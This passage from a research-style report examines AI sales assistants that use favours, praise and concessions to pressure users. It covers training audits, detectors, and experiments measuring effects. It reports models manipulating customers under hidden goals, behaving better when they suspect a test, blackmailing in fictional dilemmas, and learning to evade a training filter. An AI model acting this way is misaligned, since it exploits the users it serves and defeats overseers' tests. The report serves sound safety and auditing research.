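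In a trial on 100 websites, Javo raised revenue per visitor by 10.0% compared with no agent. Among people who used the chat, its conversion rate was 21.6% higher than with an agent based on GPT-5.2. Auditors checked 2,000 of Javo's conversations for unauthorised offers, unsupported claims and pressure tactics such as false urgency, and found very few. The audit would not have flagged an authorised discount offered just before a request, and Tannenbaum does not report how often Javo made such offers.

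The trial also indicates that even a small effect could matter. In its comparison with human staff, Javo converted about 11% of the people it talked to. If a favour raised that to 14%, the correlation between favour and compliance would be about 0.05, half the rough guess for chatbots given earlier. If 5% of conversations contained the favour, distinguishing that rise from chance would take roughly 20,000 conversations. Javo's training data included about 800,000 conversations with a known outcome.

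Some companies reward warmth directly. Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching LLM to be Persuasive*, trained a price-negotiation agent for Alibaba's travel business, Fliggy, using rewards that included a language model's score for "emotional value". In a live test on 9,653 conversations, the agent's task success rate was 5.9 percentage points higher than that of an older type of dialogue system. The test compared whole systems, so it doesn't show whether the warmth helped.

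### Testing the model as it trains

A developer can look for the pattern directly by running the same test prompts on successive checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training). Each prompt would be run with and without an instruction to sell memberships, as in the test of intent that Carroll and colleagues proposed. If favours become more common only with the instruction, training is teaching the model to use them to sell. Detecting a rise from 5% to 10% takes about 430 conversations per checkpoint and a reliable way to label the conversations.

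Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, used a similar method for other kinds of misbehaviour. They tracked the scores of four versions of a small Claude model on several alignment tests throughout a reinforcement learning run. This can reveal a problem before any customer uses the model, and knowing when the problem appeared helps to identify the data or reward responsible.

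A test with simulated users would miss behaviour that its prompts don't trigger. If the pattern appears with only 2% of users, 430 conversations with a representative mix of users would include about nine that could reveal it. The simulated users should therefore vary in how grateful, lonely or hurried they seem, and the developer should report the results for each type separately.

The assistant's name may also matter. Kutasov and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more in their fictional scenarios when the AI in the story wasn't called Claude. Operators often give assistants a brand name, so a test that uses the developer's name for the assistant could underestimate the problem.

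### Testing the reward and its data

When the reward comes from a reward model, a second model that predicts human preferences, a developer can test before training begins whether it favours combining a favour with a request. The test compares the scores of four conversations: one with a favour, such as a discount, followed by a request, one with only the favour, one with only the same request, and one with neither. If the discount adds 0.5 to the score when no request follows and 0.8 when one does, the reward model favours the combination. Comparing only the two conversations that contain the request would prove little, because a discount is worth having and could raise the score by itself.

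The conversations being compared must match in other respects. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, had a language model rewrite answers to add a feature such as sycophancy, then rewrite them again to remove it, so that any side effects of rewriting would appear in both versions. Language models used as judges preferred the sycophantic version about 75–85% of the time, while people preferred it about 50% of the time. Reward models preferred it about as often as people did. All five reward models tested in *One Bias After Another* (2026) also favoured agreement with the user, though the four newer ones did much better than the oldest.

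Some evidence suggests that such tests predict what training will do. For each of many prompts, Shapira and colleagues had public reward models score 64 replies that endorsed a user's mistake and 64 that corrected it. On 30–40% of prompts, the endorsements scored higher on average. The researchers then had a model write several replies to each prompt and kept the one with the highest score. Choosing from more replies made the chosen one more sycophantic on the prompts where endorsements had scored higher, and less sycophantic on the others.

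This kind of test would catch a reward that encourages the pattern even if the model hasn't learned it yet. Checking only the average scores could miss a few favours that score exceptionally high. These matter more the harder the developer optimises, so the highest scores need checking too. Comparing the reward model with human preferences might not reveal the problem, because people like favours, and a reward model that matched their preferences perfectly could still encourage the pattern. The test can't be used when the reward is the sale itself, because then there is no reward model to test.

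Developers can next check the preference data from which the reward model learns. In pairs where only one reply contains a favour before a request, they can count how often people chose that reply. Bharadwaj and colleagues did this for other features in 2,500 training examples. When only one answer was formatted as a list, for instance, people had chosen it 65.5% of the time. Meta could also have spotted its problem with a simple count, since messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive a heart.

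An audit should record who gave each rating. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that a reward becomes more sycophantic when the people who write the prompts also rate the replies. The same could apply to favours, because only the person who received one has a reason to feel grateful or indebted. If users rate conversations that include favours more highly than independent readers of the same transcripts do, the difference may reflect those feelings more than the quality of the help. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) proposes an audit for a related bias caused by changes in the rater's state.

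Data audits take little effort, but they find only what is in the data. They miss any new tactics a model develops during reinforcement learning, and a pattern that appears in only a handful of pairs will look like noise.

### Looking inside the model

Researchers can also monitor a model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. A persona vector is a direction in those activations that corresponds to a character trait. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that researchers start from a description of the trait, collect activations from replies that show it and replies that don't, and subtract one average from the other. They can then check whether training moves the model along that direction. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) describes vectors for evil, sycophancy and hallucination, and reports that adding or subtracting them changes the model's behaviour,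 which suggests that the link is causal.

The sycophancy vector would probably make a poor detector of reciprocity pressure. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) reports that its vector rarely produced emotional validation, but sympathy was a large part of what the reciprocal chatbots offered in Zhan's experiment. A developer could build a new vector by contrasting two sets of conversations with the same discounts and the same requests, using a system prompt that tells the model to use discounts to make users feel obliged in one set and to offer them whenever they save the user money in the other.

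Such a vector might reveal a general shift towards strategic giving before it was obvious in transcripts. However, persona vectors represent broad traits, so they may miss the favour-then-request sequence, which depends on the order of events over several messages. The vector might measure friendliness instead, and averaging could hide a change that affected only a few users.

Reading the model's written reasoning is easier but not very reliable. Williams and colleagues asked their trained models to reason before replying, and found that the reasoning almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user. A shop's assistant could likewise write in its reasoning that it offered the code to be kind.

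### Repairing the model

Training a model on good replies to conversations like the ones it failed can improve its test score without making it much safer, which makes the test less informative. After Claude 4 models blackmailed or sabotaged people in fictional dilemmas, Kutasov and colleagues trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 similar dilemmas in which the AI behaved well. Its rate of misbehaviour on the test fell only from 22% to 15%. The rate fell to about 3% when the replies also explained the ethical reasons for the choice, and to about 1% with nearly three times as much data. But training on cases like the test did not reduce misbehaviour in separate automated audits.

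Training worked better with data in which a user faced the ethical dilemma and the AI gave careful advice, which Claude had rewritten to fit Anthropic's statement of the model's values. About 3 million tokens (word fragments) of this data produced the same improvement as 85 million tokens of test-like cases, and the resulting model also did better in the broader audit. When the advice was not rewritten, 19% of the trained model's test responses were still misaligned.

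This suggests that training an assistant not to offer discount codes before mentioning the members' club might not stop it from using compliments or confidences instead. Training conversations could instead include a sales manager who asks whether to send a client a hamper the week before a contract renewal, with a reply that explains when a gift puts unfair pressure on someone. To find out whether the assistant applies this to other kinds of favour, the developer should leave some kinds out of the training data and use them only for testing. Nobody has reported trying this, and blackmail in a fictional office is so different from offering a discount code that the earlier result may not apply.

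Repair will also be fragile if the reward stays the same. The improvements in Kutasov and colleagues' experiments survived further reinforcement learning, but that training rewarded harmless behaviour. They say they don't expect their methods to stop a model from exploiting a reward that encourages it to do so. A shop that repaired its assistant and then resumed rewarding it for sign-ups could bring the pattern back.

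Developers can change the reward by subtracting a penalty whenever the unwanted behaviour appears. Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest penalty that stops training from increasing a behaviour. In the worked example it would be 0.03, equal to the extra reward that the favour earned. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) shows why an explicit penalty may be necessary. A reward model fitted to an AI's preference labels gave sycophancy a positive weight, even though the AI had been following a constitution that discourages it. Penalising sycophancy made the model less sensitive to users' stated opinions.

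A training penalty requires a detector, and the model will learn to exploit the detector's mistakes. When Williams and colleagues used a language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data, their booking assistant stopped lying about the ticket and began steering users away from booking, which was harder for the filter to detect. Similarly, a filter that looked for phrases such as "after all I've done for you" might leave a model that still uses favours to influence users but never mentions them. Penalising every favour followed by a request would also punish ordinary help.

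The developer could also reward a better outcome, for example by counting only members who actively choose to renew after three months. Members who forget to cancel would then add nothing to the reward. A favour could still raise the reward by bringing in people who turn out to like the club, but the outcome harms these people least.

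## Finding the pattern in conversations

To penalise or audit a chatbot's use of favours to win agreement to a request, someone first has to find those favours in transcripts. Researchers have built several tests for manipulation by chatbots, but most don't cover favours. In the one dataset that labels the tactic, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro missed more than half of the cases.

### What the tests cover

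*ChatbotManip* (Contro, Deol and colleagues, 2025) labels conversations for seven tactics, including reciprocity pressure. *CogManip* (Yue, Yan and colleagues, 2026) scores models on 15 strategies, including "sycophancy feed", which is praise or sympathy with an ulterior purpose, and "feint and bait", which includes feigned concessions.

*The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026) sets out PUPPET, a taxonomy of 17 tactics. It includes flattery but not favours. Its example of foot-in-the-door is to call a full programme a big commitment and suggest a free trial instead, which looks more like door-in-the-face.

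In the Google DeepMind study *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) counted eight manipulative cues, such as appeals to fear and false urgency. They describe the 2025 benchmark DarkBench as covering sycophancy and tactics for retaining users, among other patterns.

| Test | Favours | Compliments | Concessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatbotManip | Yes | No | No |
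| CogManip | No | Yes | Yes |
| PUPPET | No | Yes | Partly |
| Google DeepMind's eight cues | No | No | No |

Google DeepMind's researchers chose their cues after consulting experts on which ones most threaten people's ability to deliberate. The cue closest to a favour is a false promise. An assistant that kept its promises could therefore get a perfect score even if it did a real favour before every request.

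### The dataset that includes favours

Contro and colleagues generated their conversations with GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 405B, all models from 2024. Each prompt described a situation, such as a family going through airport security, and an outcome for the chatbot to push, such as buying a fast pass. Most prompts also specified a tactic, while others called only for the chatbot to be persuasive or helpful. The model then wrote both sides of the conversation, so the dataset can't show how real people respond.

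Seven people annotated 553 of the conversations. They saw manipulation in 84% of those written to show a tactic, 75% of those written to be persuasive and 10% of those written to be helpful. When models were prompted only to be persuasive, their most common tactics were gaslighting, stoking fear and guilt-tripping. This is weak evidence that those models did not use favours by default.

The annotators agreed less about reciprocity pressure than about manipulation in general. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, was 0.29 for reciprocity pressure and 0.61 for manipulation. Gwet's AC1, a similar measure that corrects for chance differently, was 0.74 for reciprocity pressure and 0.80 for manipulation.

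Alpha and AC1 differ so much for reciprocity pressure because the label is rare. Two people who seldom use a label will agree most of the time simply by leaving it out, and AC1 gives them more credit for this than alpha does. If the ratings were plain yes-or-no answers, the measures would be approximately:

alpha = 1 − *d* / *x*

AC1 = 1 − *d* / (1 − *x*)

Here *d* is the share of pairs of ratings that disagree, *x* is 2*p*(1 − *p*), and *p* is the share of ratings that say yes. Values of 0.29 and 0.74 give a *d* of about 0.19 and a *p* of about 0.16. These figures suggest that an annotator saw reciprocity pressure in about 16% of conversations, and that when one annotator saw it, a second agreed only about 40% of the time. The high AC1 mostly reflects agreement that the tactic was absent.

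Software did no better. Gemini 2.5 Pro found 44% of the conversations the annotators had marked for reciprocity pressure (a recall of 0.44), and 61% of its flags were right (a precision of 0.61). Its F1 score, which combines the two, was 0.51. A much smaller model trained on the dataset had a recall of 0.21 and an F1 of 0.28. Both models had lower recall for reciprocity pressure than for any other tactic.

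Some of these errors may be the annotators' rather than the software's. The dataset has only 719 reviews of 553 conversations, so most conversations had a single annotator. A detector's label counted as wrong if it differed from that person's, even if a second annotator would have chosen the same label as the detector.

### Why detectors miss it

Many other tactics are visible in a single message. Gemini detected 91% of the conversations that stoked fear. Flattery also seems easy to recognise. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), a language model's ratings of flattery matched people's ratings at least as well as people's matched each other.

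When an AI system uses a favour to put pressure on a user, each message looks like good service on its own. A discount code helps the user, and it is normal for a shop to mention its members' club. A judge could detect reciprocity pressure only from the order of the two messages and the purpose of the first, and that purpose is usually in a system prompt the judge can't read. The annotators also saw fewer other tactics in the conversations written to show reciprocity pressure, so a detector had fewer clues.

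Gemini 2.5 Pro is now an old model, and a current one might do better. *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) is the closest test of newer judges. It studies assistants that exploit what customers reveal about themselves. In one example, an airline customer says that money is extremely tight and asks whether to take a $150 voucher or a $420 refund. With no sales goal, the model recommended the refund in all 20 samples. When given a hidden instruction to promote the voucher, it gave the customer's tight finances as a reason to take the voucher.

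Language models with no training on the task, including GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3.6 Flash, averaged at most 62% accuracy at recognising such exploitative replies, compared with 50% for guessing. Detectors that Jiang and colleagues trained on examples reached 79%.

It was harder to tell whether the operator had asked for a sales pitch when the system prompt told the assistant to hide its goal. Detectors trained only on openly pursued goals scored 53%, where 50% is chance and 100% is perfect. Training on several styles of instruction raised the score to 84%. Training on examples from many kinds of system prompt might similarly improve a detector for favours, but this study did not label favours.

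### Praise and feigned concessions

CogManip tests compliments and concessions in 1,000 scenarios. In each, one of 13 models, ranging from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-5.4, talked for four turns with GPT-4o, which played the user. The tested model had a hidden goal and a description of the user's weaknesses. GPT-4o also scored every strategy in each conversation from 0 to 10, and how well the user resisted from 0 to 1.

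Strategic praise was among the three most common strategies, with an average score above 3. Feigned concessions averaged below 1, but each extra point was associated with a drop of 0.12 in the user's resistance, compared with 0.03 for each extra point of praise.

This is weak evidence that concessions work better than praise. The analysis uses only 65 averages, one for each model in each of five types of scenario. A full point is also a big change for a strategy whose average score is below one. Models that feigned concessions may have relied more on other strategies too, and the same judge scored both the concessions and the resistance.

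The instructions probably affected the scores as well. Yue and colleagues told the simulated user to waver 30–60% of the time when a reply targeted its weaknesses. They told the judge not to give zeros lightly, and let it read the tested model's private reasoning, which outside auditors usually can't see. The judge's total scores had a correlation of only 0.46 with human annotators' scores, after adjusting for differences in how harshly the annotators scored.

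Simulated conversations may exaggerate the problem, since Akbulut and colleagues found more manipulative cues in them than in real conversations. CogManip is more useful for comparing models under the same conditions than for estimating how often users encounter these tactics.

### Showing the tactics to users

An interface called DISARM labels a chatbot's manipulative tactics during the conversation. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* tested it on 488 people who asked for advice from a chatbot with a harmful hidden goal. After the chatbot's third reply, half of the participants saw a warning that the chatbot could be manipulative. From then on, tags marked the replies that used a tactic, and users could open a tag to see the relevant phrase, the name of the tactic and the goal it might serve.

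On a 100-point scale, people's beliefs moved 3.3 points towards the chatbot's goal with the interface and 15.3 points without it. The tags marked the PUPPET tactics, so they would have marked flattery but not a discount code.

The tags were also unusually accurate because the chatbot supplied them. Before each reply, it had to choose at most one tactic and one hidden incentive, and the interface displayed that choice. The researchers had first tried to identify tactics from the text alone, but when two of them labelled 100 replies, they agreed only moderately, with kappas (another measure that allows for chance) of 0.35 to 0.49. A language model's labels barely agreed with theirs, with kappas of 0.01 to 0.11.

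A shop that used favours to manipulate customers would have little reason to show them the assistant's plan, so an independent version of DISARM would need to detect manipulation from the conversation. It would also raise false alarms. The experiment couldn't measure their effects because every participant talked to a manipulative chatbot. The same warnings might have made people distrust good advice from an honest chatbot.

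Auditors can't rely on users to point out the tactic. Even with the warnings on screen, people questioned the chatbot's motives in fewer than 5% of their messages. A user's silence is therefore weak evidence that they noticed nothing.

Finding a tactic in a conversation doesn't show that it worked. Shen and colleagues applied four existing detection methods to 1,035 people's conversations with GPT-4o. Of the resulting scores, only a general rating of persuasiveness was related to how much people's beliefs had changed, with a correlation of 0.14.

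### Labels for favours and requests

A judge asked whether a conversation contains reciprocity pressure must answer several questions at once, including one about motive that may be impossible to answer from the transcript. An auditor could instead have the judge label what is visible in each message, then use ordinary code to work out the order of the labeled messages and the distance between them. None of the tests above works this way, so the accuracy of this approach is unknown.

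The table applies six labels to the members' club and courier versions of the boot shop conversation.

| Label | Question | Members' club | Courier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favour | What did the assistant give? | A code worth £8 | A code worth £8 |
| Requested | Did the user ask for it? | No | No |
| Request | What did the assistant ask for? | £6 a month | A phone number |
| Who gains | Who benefits most if the user agrees? | The shop | The user |
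| Distance | How many assistant messages later did the request come? | One | One |
| Invokes the favour | Does the request mention the favour? | No | Yes, to say that the code works either way |

If the assistant asks for two things, each request needs its own set of labels. A compliment or a concession can go in the "favour" row, with a note of its type. For a concession, the auditor should also record what the user had refused and whether the assistant claimed to be making an exception.

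The most suspicious combination is an unrequested favour followed closely by a request that mainly benefits the operator. The data should also include favours the user asked for, because people may feel grateful for those too. The distance between favour and request should be recorded as a number rather than judged against a cutoff, because the experiments on people don't identify a point at which a favour stops having an effect.

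When an AI system mentions the favour in a request, it may be pressing the user or reassuring them. Auditors should count both kinds of mention and record which kind each one is, because in Goei's pretest people felt more obliged after a confederate told them not to worry about repaying him.

Labelers will probably disagree most about "who gains". A members' club can be a good deal for a regular customer, and a phone number given to a courier may end up on a marketing list. At least two people should independently label a few hundred conversations before a model labels the rest. The auditor should then publish both alpha and AC1 for each label, since either could mislead alone.

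### Whether the favours depend on a goal

These labels can show that a favour came before a request, but not that the assistant did the favour for the sake of the request. Contingency, a simple form of the test of intent that Carroll and colleagues proposed, compares the same assistant with and without a hidden goal:

contingency = favour rate with the goal − favour rate without it

Suppose the shop's assistant does an unrequested favour in 38% of test conversations when its system prompt tells it to sell memberships, and in 22% when that instruction is missing. The 22% looks like ordinary service, and the difference of 16 percentage points, its contingency, appears to be due to the instruction. With 400 conversations for each version of the prompt, the 95% interval runs from about 10 to 22 points. With 100 for each, it runs from about 3 to 29, which is too wide to give a good estimate of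 the effect's size.

Jiang and colleagues made this kind of comparison for sales pitches. They recorded which of two options each model recommended by default, then made the other option the operator's goal. Nine open models pushed that other option in 13.9% of replies without the goal and in 54.1% with it, a difference of about 40 percentage points. Adding a promise of 100 points for success raised the rate to 69.3%. One closed model, GPT-6.1-sol, never exceeded 2.1% under any instruction.

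They also tested whether the assistants targeted vulnerable people, by pairing messages such as "I feel very anxious about this" with calm equivalents. In the open models, the goal increased exploitation of the customer's situation by 6.7 points more for anxious customers than for calm ones. An auditor could similarly pair grateful users with indifferent ones to check whether an assistant saves its favours for people likely to return them.

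The closest evidence on concessions comes from an extra experiment in CogManip. DeepSeek-V3.2 scored very slightly higher on feigned concessions (0.16 points on a ten-point scale) when told to pursue a particular outcome than when told to be objective and respect the user's autonomy.

Contingency can mislead in both directions. An assistant told to sell memberships will talk more about prices, and may mention discount codes simply because they are relevant. It would be fairer to compare it with a version told to mention the club without trying to sign anyone up.

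An assistant with a contingency of zero may still be manipulating users. If its developer trained it on sales, it may have learned to do favours whether or not the system prompt contains a goal, so the auditor needs to compare it with a copy from before that training. A high contingency doesn't show who is responsible, because the operator may have written "offer the code, then mention the club" into the system prompt.

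The measure also requires running the assistant without its goal. The developer and the operator can do that, but a consumer group with only transcripts usually can't.

### Why most flags would be wrong

Reciprocity pressure may be rare in ordinary use, and even a fairly accurate detector of a rare behaviour produces mostly false alarms. Suppose 1% of 10,000 conversations contain it. A detector with Gemini's recall of 0.44 would find 44 of the 100 real cases. If it also wrongly flagged 5% of the other 9,900, it would raise 495 false alarms. Only 44 of its 539 flags, or about 8%, would be correct.

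The assumed false-alarm rate of 5% is reasonable. If 16% of the conversations in ChatbotManip contained the tactic, as estimated above, Gemini's precision and recall would imply a rate of about 5%. Its precision there was much higher than 8% because the tactic was much more common.

| True cases | Recall | False-alarm rate | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.44 | 5% | 8% |
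| 1% | 0.90 | 5% | 15% |
| 1% | 0.44 | 1% | 31% |
| 1% | 0.44 | 0.1% | 82% |
| 10% | 0.44 | 5% | 49% |

Reducing false alarms helps much more than catching more real cases. Jiang's trained detectors were 79% accurate on a test in which half the replies were exploitative. In practice, where such replies are rarer, a much larger share of the replies they flag would be false alarms.

Such a detector can still narrow the search. Reading 539 conversations to find 44 real cases is much quicker than reading 10,000, though it would be unfair to accuse an operator based on a single flag. The share of flagged conversations is also a bad estimate of how common the behaviour is. Here it is 5.4%, more than five times the true rate.

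Detector errors do less harm when the auditor compares two versions of an assistant, because false alarms occur in both and largely cancel out. If a detector for favours had the same error rates, the measured contingency would be the true one multiplied by the difference between recall and the false-alarm rate. In the earlier example that is 16 × (0.44 − 0.05), or about 6 points. The auditor could still detect this smaller effect, but it would take about 560 conversations per version, compared with about 125 if every label were right. This works only if the detector makes mistakes equally often in both versions, which the auditor should check by hand on a sample of each.

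### Models that suspect a test

Models now often identify a conversation as a possible test, and when they do, they may behave better than they would with customers. They might be less likely to identify a routine chat about boots as a test than a dramatic ethical dilemma, but an auditor can't assume this.

This problem particularly affects contingency, because the hidden goal may be what lets the model recognise the test. If the model becomes cautious only when it sees the goal, it will do fewer favours in the condition where the auditor is looking for more, and the measured contingency will be too low. CogManip's prompt, which lists a "hidden KPI" and the user's vulnerabilities, looks especially artificial. GPT-6.1-sol's very low rate of sales pitches may be a sign of good training, or the model may have recognised the test.

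An auditor can make a test harder to recognise by using the operator's real system prompt and opening messages from real customers, with their permission. The favour rate in the test should then be close to the rate in the shop's own logs. If the assistant does favours in 38% of real conversations but only 25% of test conversations with the same prompt and similar customers, the test probably understates the behaviour.

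## Measuring whether it changes what people do

Counting an assistant's favours measures its propensity, or how often it shows a behaviour under stated conditions, but not efficacy, which is how much the behaviour changes what people believe or do. Akbulut and colleagues measured both for other manipulative tactics and found that propensity predicted efficacy poorly. Nobody has reported a similar experiment on favours from a current chatbot, but the 1997 experiment on desktop computers could serve as a model for one.

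### Google DeepMind's nine experiments

The study consisted of nine experiments on public policy, finance and health, with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. Participants first used a scale from 0 to 100 to show how much they supported a policy, how they would divide a hypothetical sum between a safe fund and a risky one, or which of two food supplements they preferred.

The researchers then randomly divided participants into three groups. One group read cards that favoured one side. The other two talked to Gemini 3 Pro for at least five exchanges while it pursued a hidden goal, such as winning support for the policy. In the system prompt, the researchers instructed the model to use specific manipulative tactics with one of these groups. For the other, they gave it the goal but no tactics, and instructed it not to deceive people or invent facts.

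Afterwards, participants gave their view again and made two decisions. One involved no money, such as whether to sign a petition or consult an adviser. The other involved bonus money the researchers had promised them. They could donate it to a campaign group, stake it on their investment strategy or exchange it for a trial of the supplement. The campaign groups, funds and supplements were fictitious, but participants learned this only at the end.

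A model judge found manipulative cues in 30.3% of replies when the prompt called for them and in 8.8% when the prompt gave only the goal. The researchers counted cues only in the policy conversations.

The table gives percentages calculated from the study's counts. "View strengthened" covers people who started neutral or on the promoted side and moved at least halfway from their starting point to that side's end of the scale. "Changed sides" covers people who started on the other side.

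| Subject | Outcome | Told to manipulate | Given only the goal | Cards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | View strengthened | 56% | 55% | 47% |
| Policy | Changed sides | 49% | 46% | 31% |
| Policy | Signed the petition | 40% | 39% | 34% |
| Policy | Donated | 15% | 15% | 12% |
| Finance | View strengthened | 49% | 42% | 17% |
| Finance | Changed sides | 65% | 62% | 35% |
| Finance | Asked for an adviser | 20% | 19% | 17% |
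| Finance | Invested the bonus | 62% | 60% | 52% |
| Health | View strengthened | 59% | 50% | 58% |
| Health | Changed sides | 55% | 41% | 46% |
| Health | Asked for an adviser | 21% | 21% | 20% |
| Health | Paid for a trial | 11% | 10% | 10% |

Telling the model to manipulate made a statistically significant difference to only three of the twelve outcomes: strengthened views in finance, and both measures of belief in health. It made no detectable difference to what people did. In the policy experiments, using more than three times as many cues had no detectable effect on any outcome.

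The cues may still have had an effect. For the petition, the data are compatible with anything from a fall of about 2 percentage points to a rise of about 5. A rise near 5 points would matter in a real campaign.

Compared with the cards, both versions of the model persuaded more people to sign the petition and to invest their bonus. Neither version had a clear effect on the other four decisions. These comparisons can't separate manipulation from ordinary persuasion, because the study had no group that talked to an impartial chatbot. The cards were also more persuasive in some experiments than in others. In the health experiments, where the researchers presented them as reviews from a focus group, the cards strengthened more people's views than the model did when it had only a goal.

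People changed less in conversations where the model appealed to guilt or fear, but their beliefs changed more where it maligned other groups or cast doubt on other sources of information. The model may have appealed to guilt mainly when someone was already resisting, so these correlations don't show that appealing to guilt backfires. But an auditor who scored models by how often they appealed to guilt could rank a less persuasive model as more dangerous.

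People in India were more likely than those in the other two countries to make commitments in the policy and health experiments, but less likely to strengthen their views. A change in belief is therefore an unreliable sign of a change in behaviour. The country comparisons combined all three groups, including the people who read cards, so they don't show that the model had a different effect in India.

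### Why frequency cannot stand in for effect

The number of extra people who comply depends on how often the assistant does a favour and on how much each favour matters:

extra compliance = share of conversations with a favour × effect of the favour

Suppose one shop's assistant does a favour before a request in 40% of conversations, and the favour raises compliance by 1 percentage point. That gives four extra acceptances per 1,000 conversations. Another shop's assistant does this in only 5% of conversations, but its favours raise compliance by 12 points, which gives six extra acceptances per 1,000. The first assistant would look eight times worse if we measured only how often each one does favours, even though its favours lead to fewer extra acceptances.

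Frequency is still worth measuring because, under El-Sayed's definition of process harm, an attempt to exploit someone's sense of debt can be wrong even if it fails. Frequency is also the only measure available before anyone has used the model. But a low rate doesn't show that an assistant is harmless, and a drop in the rate after retraining doesn't show that the assistant's influence has fallen.

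### Agents with hidden incentives

*Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a smaller randomised study, also found that adding tactics made little difference. Its 233 participants each discussed three decisions with an agent based on GPT-4o. Some chose between products, such as fitness trackers, and others chose how to handle an emotional problem, such as a conflict with a close friend. Every decision had one good option and three harmful ones, such as a cheap tracker with an expensive subscription.

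A neutral agent tried to help. A manipulative agent had a hidden incentive in its prompt: 100 points for steering the person to one particular harmful option, 50 for either of the others and none for the good one. A third agent had the same incentive and a list of eleven tactics, which included flattery, guilt trips and false urgency, but not favours.

| Agent | Shifts to a harmful option, purchases | Shifts to a harmful option, emotional problems |
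|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 28.3% | 12.8% |
| Hidden incentive | 61.4% | 42.3% |
| Hidden incentive and list of tactics | 59.6% | 41.5% |

These figures come from the paper's detailed results and include people who switched from one harmful option to another. The abstract gives slightly different figures for purchases.

The hidden incentive roughly doubled the rate of harmful shifts for purchases and tripled it for emotional problems. Adding a list of tactics had no measurable further effect. However, the agent without the list was also instructed to consider the person's vulnerabilities and choose a strategy. The study therefore shows that GPT-4o didn't need a list of tactics to manipulate people, not that tactics are unimportant.

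The results are also less certain than the reported statistics suggest. Each group had about 40 people, and the main tests treated each person's three decisions as independent. The choices were hypothetical, so nobody lost money by taking bad advice.

Most participants found the manipulative agents helpful. In the purchase scenarios, 28.9% of those whose agent had the list mentioned signs of an ulterior motive, compared with 13.2% of those whose agent did not. That difference could be due to chance. If it is real, explicit tactics made the agent's manipulation easier to notice without making it more effective.

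The study's closest measure of reciprocity was a personality score called normative commitment, which Sabour and colleagues link to reciprocity and respect for social norms. People with higher scores made better decisions about emotional problems, the opposite of what we would expect if a sense of obligation made them easier to manipulate. But the score was one of more than two dozen factors in the analysis, and it had no clear relationship with decisions about purchases. The agents also weren't instructed to do people favours, so the score is weak evidence of how people respond to a gift.

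### The missing experiment

Fogg and Nass compared people who kept using a helpful computer with people who moved to an identical one. An experiment with chatbots could use the same comparison to test whether a favour makes people more willing to help the assistant that did it.

Suppose researchers randomly assign participants to four groups. Every participant asks an assistant for advice on walking boots and receives advice of the same quality. In two groups, the assistant also gives each person a £2 voucher they didn't ask for. An assistant then asks everyone to spend three minutes rating pictures for an unrelated project. In one group with the voucher and one without, this is the assistant that gave the advice. In the other two groups, a different assistant asks in the same words.

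The table shows invented results for the share of people who agree.

| | Same assistant asks | Another assistant asks |
|---|---|---|
| Favour | 46% | 34% |
| No favour | 30% | 30% |
| Difference | 16 points | 4 points |

The effect of interest is the difference between the two differences:

effect = (favour − none, same assistant) − (favour − none, other assistant)

effect = (46 − 30) − (34 − 30) = 12 percentage points

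The voucher makes people 4 points more willing to help even an assistant that didn't give it to them, perhaps because it puts them in a good mood. The remaining 12 points depend on who gave the voucher. They are evidence that the favour works, but they don't prove that it works through a sense of debt, because they could also reflect gratitude, liking or trust.

The calculation uses four percentages, each with its own sampling error, so it needs more people than a simple comparison of two groups. With *n* people in each group, the standard error is:

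√[(0.46 × 0.54 + 0.30 × 0.70 + 0.34 × 0.66 + 0.30 × 0.70) / *n*]

With 500 people per group, the standard error is about 4.2 points, and the 95% interval runs from about 4 to 20 points. With 200 per group, the standard error is about 6.7 points, and the interval runs from about −1 to 25, which includes zero.

Even 500 people per group may be too few. An experiment of that size would detect a 12-point effect about 80% of the time. But the rough guess from earlier research was that a chatbot's favour might raise compliance by about 10 points, and some of that could come from a better mood. Detecting a 6-point effect as reliably would take almost 2,000 people per group, or nearly 8,000 altogether, which is still fewer than in Google DeepMind's study.

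Participants must also believe that the two assistants are separate. If they think both belong to the same shop, they may repay the first by helping the second. Some of the reciprocity would then appear in the 4 points, and the calculation would underestimate it. The assistants should have different names and work for different companies, and the researchers should randomize which one goes first. Changing assistants may annoy people, but it happens with and without the voucher, so most of its effect should cancel out.

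### Separating a favour from evidence of competence

People in the 1997 experiment may have worked harder for the helpful computer because its good help was evidence of competence, rather than because they felt they owed it a favour. Comparing it with another computer doesn't separate these explanations, because both apply only to the computer that helped.

The new experiment can reduce the problem by giving everyone the same advice and using a favour that requires no skill. For example, a voucher is better than a discount code that the assistant seems to have searched for.

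The request should also be one where the assistant's competence is irrelevant. A request to buy the recommended boots would be a bad choice, because someone might reasonably follow a competent assistant's advice. Asking for personal data or a rating would be better, but not a rating of the assistant's own service, since good service deserves a high score. Researchers should therefore ask people to rate something unrelated and record whether they agree to do it, not how many stars they give.

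Requests for personal data raise a similar difficulty, since people may give an assistant their phone number because they trust it to keep the number safe. Asking for something less sensitive, such as the first half of a postcode, would help, but the voucher could still make the assistant seem well-meaning.

Researchers can ask participants how competent and trustworthy they found the assistant, and whether they felt grateful or indebted. If the voucher raised ratings of competence, the problem remains. These questions must come after the request, because a questionnaire about the favour could remind people of it, as may have happened in Goei's experiment.

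### Compliments, concessions, delay and disclosure

To test compliments, the assistant can praise the person's taste instead of giving a voucher. The praise shouldn't reveal anything about the quality of the boots, or it would also count as advice.

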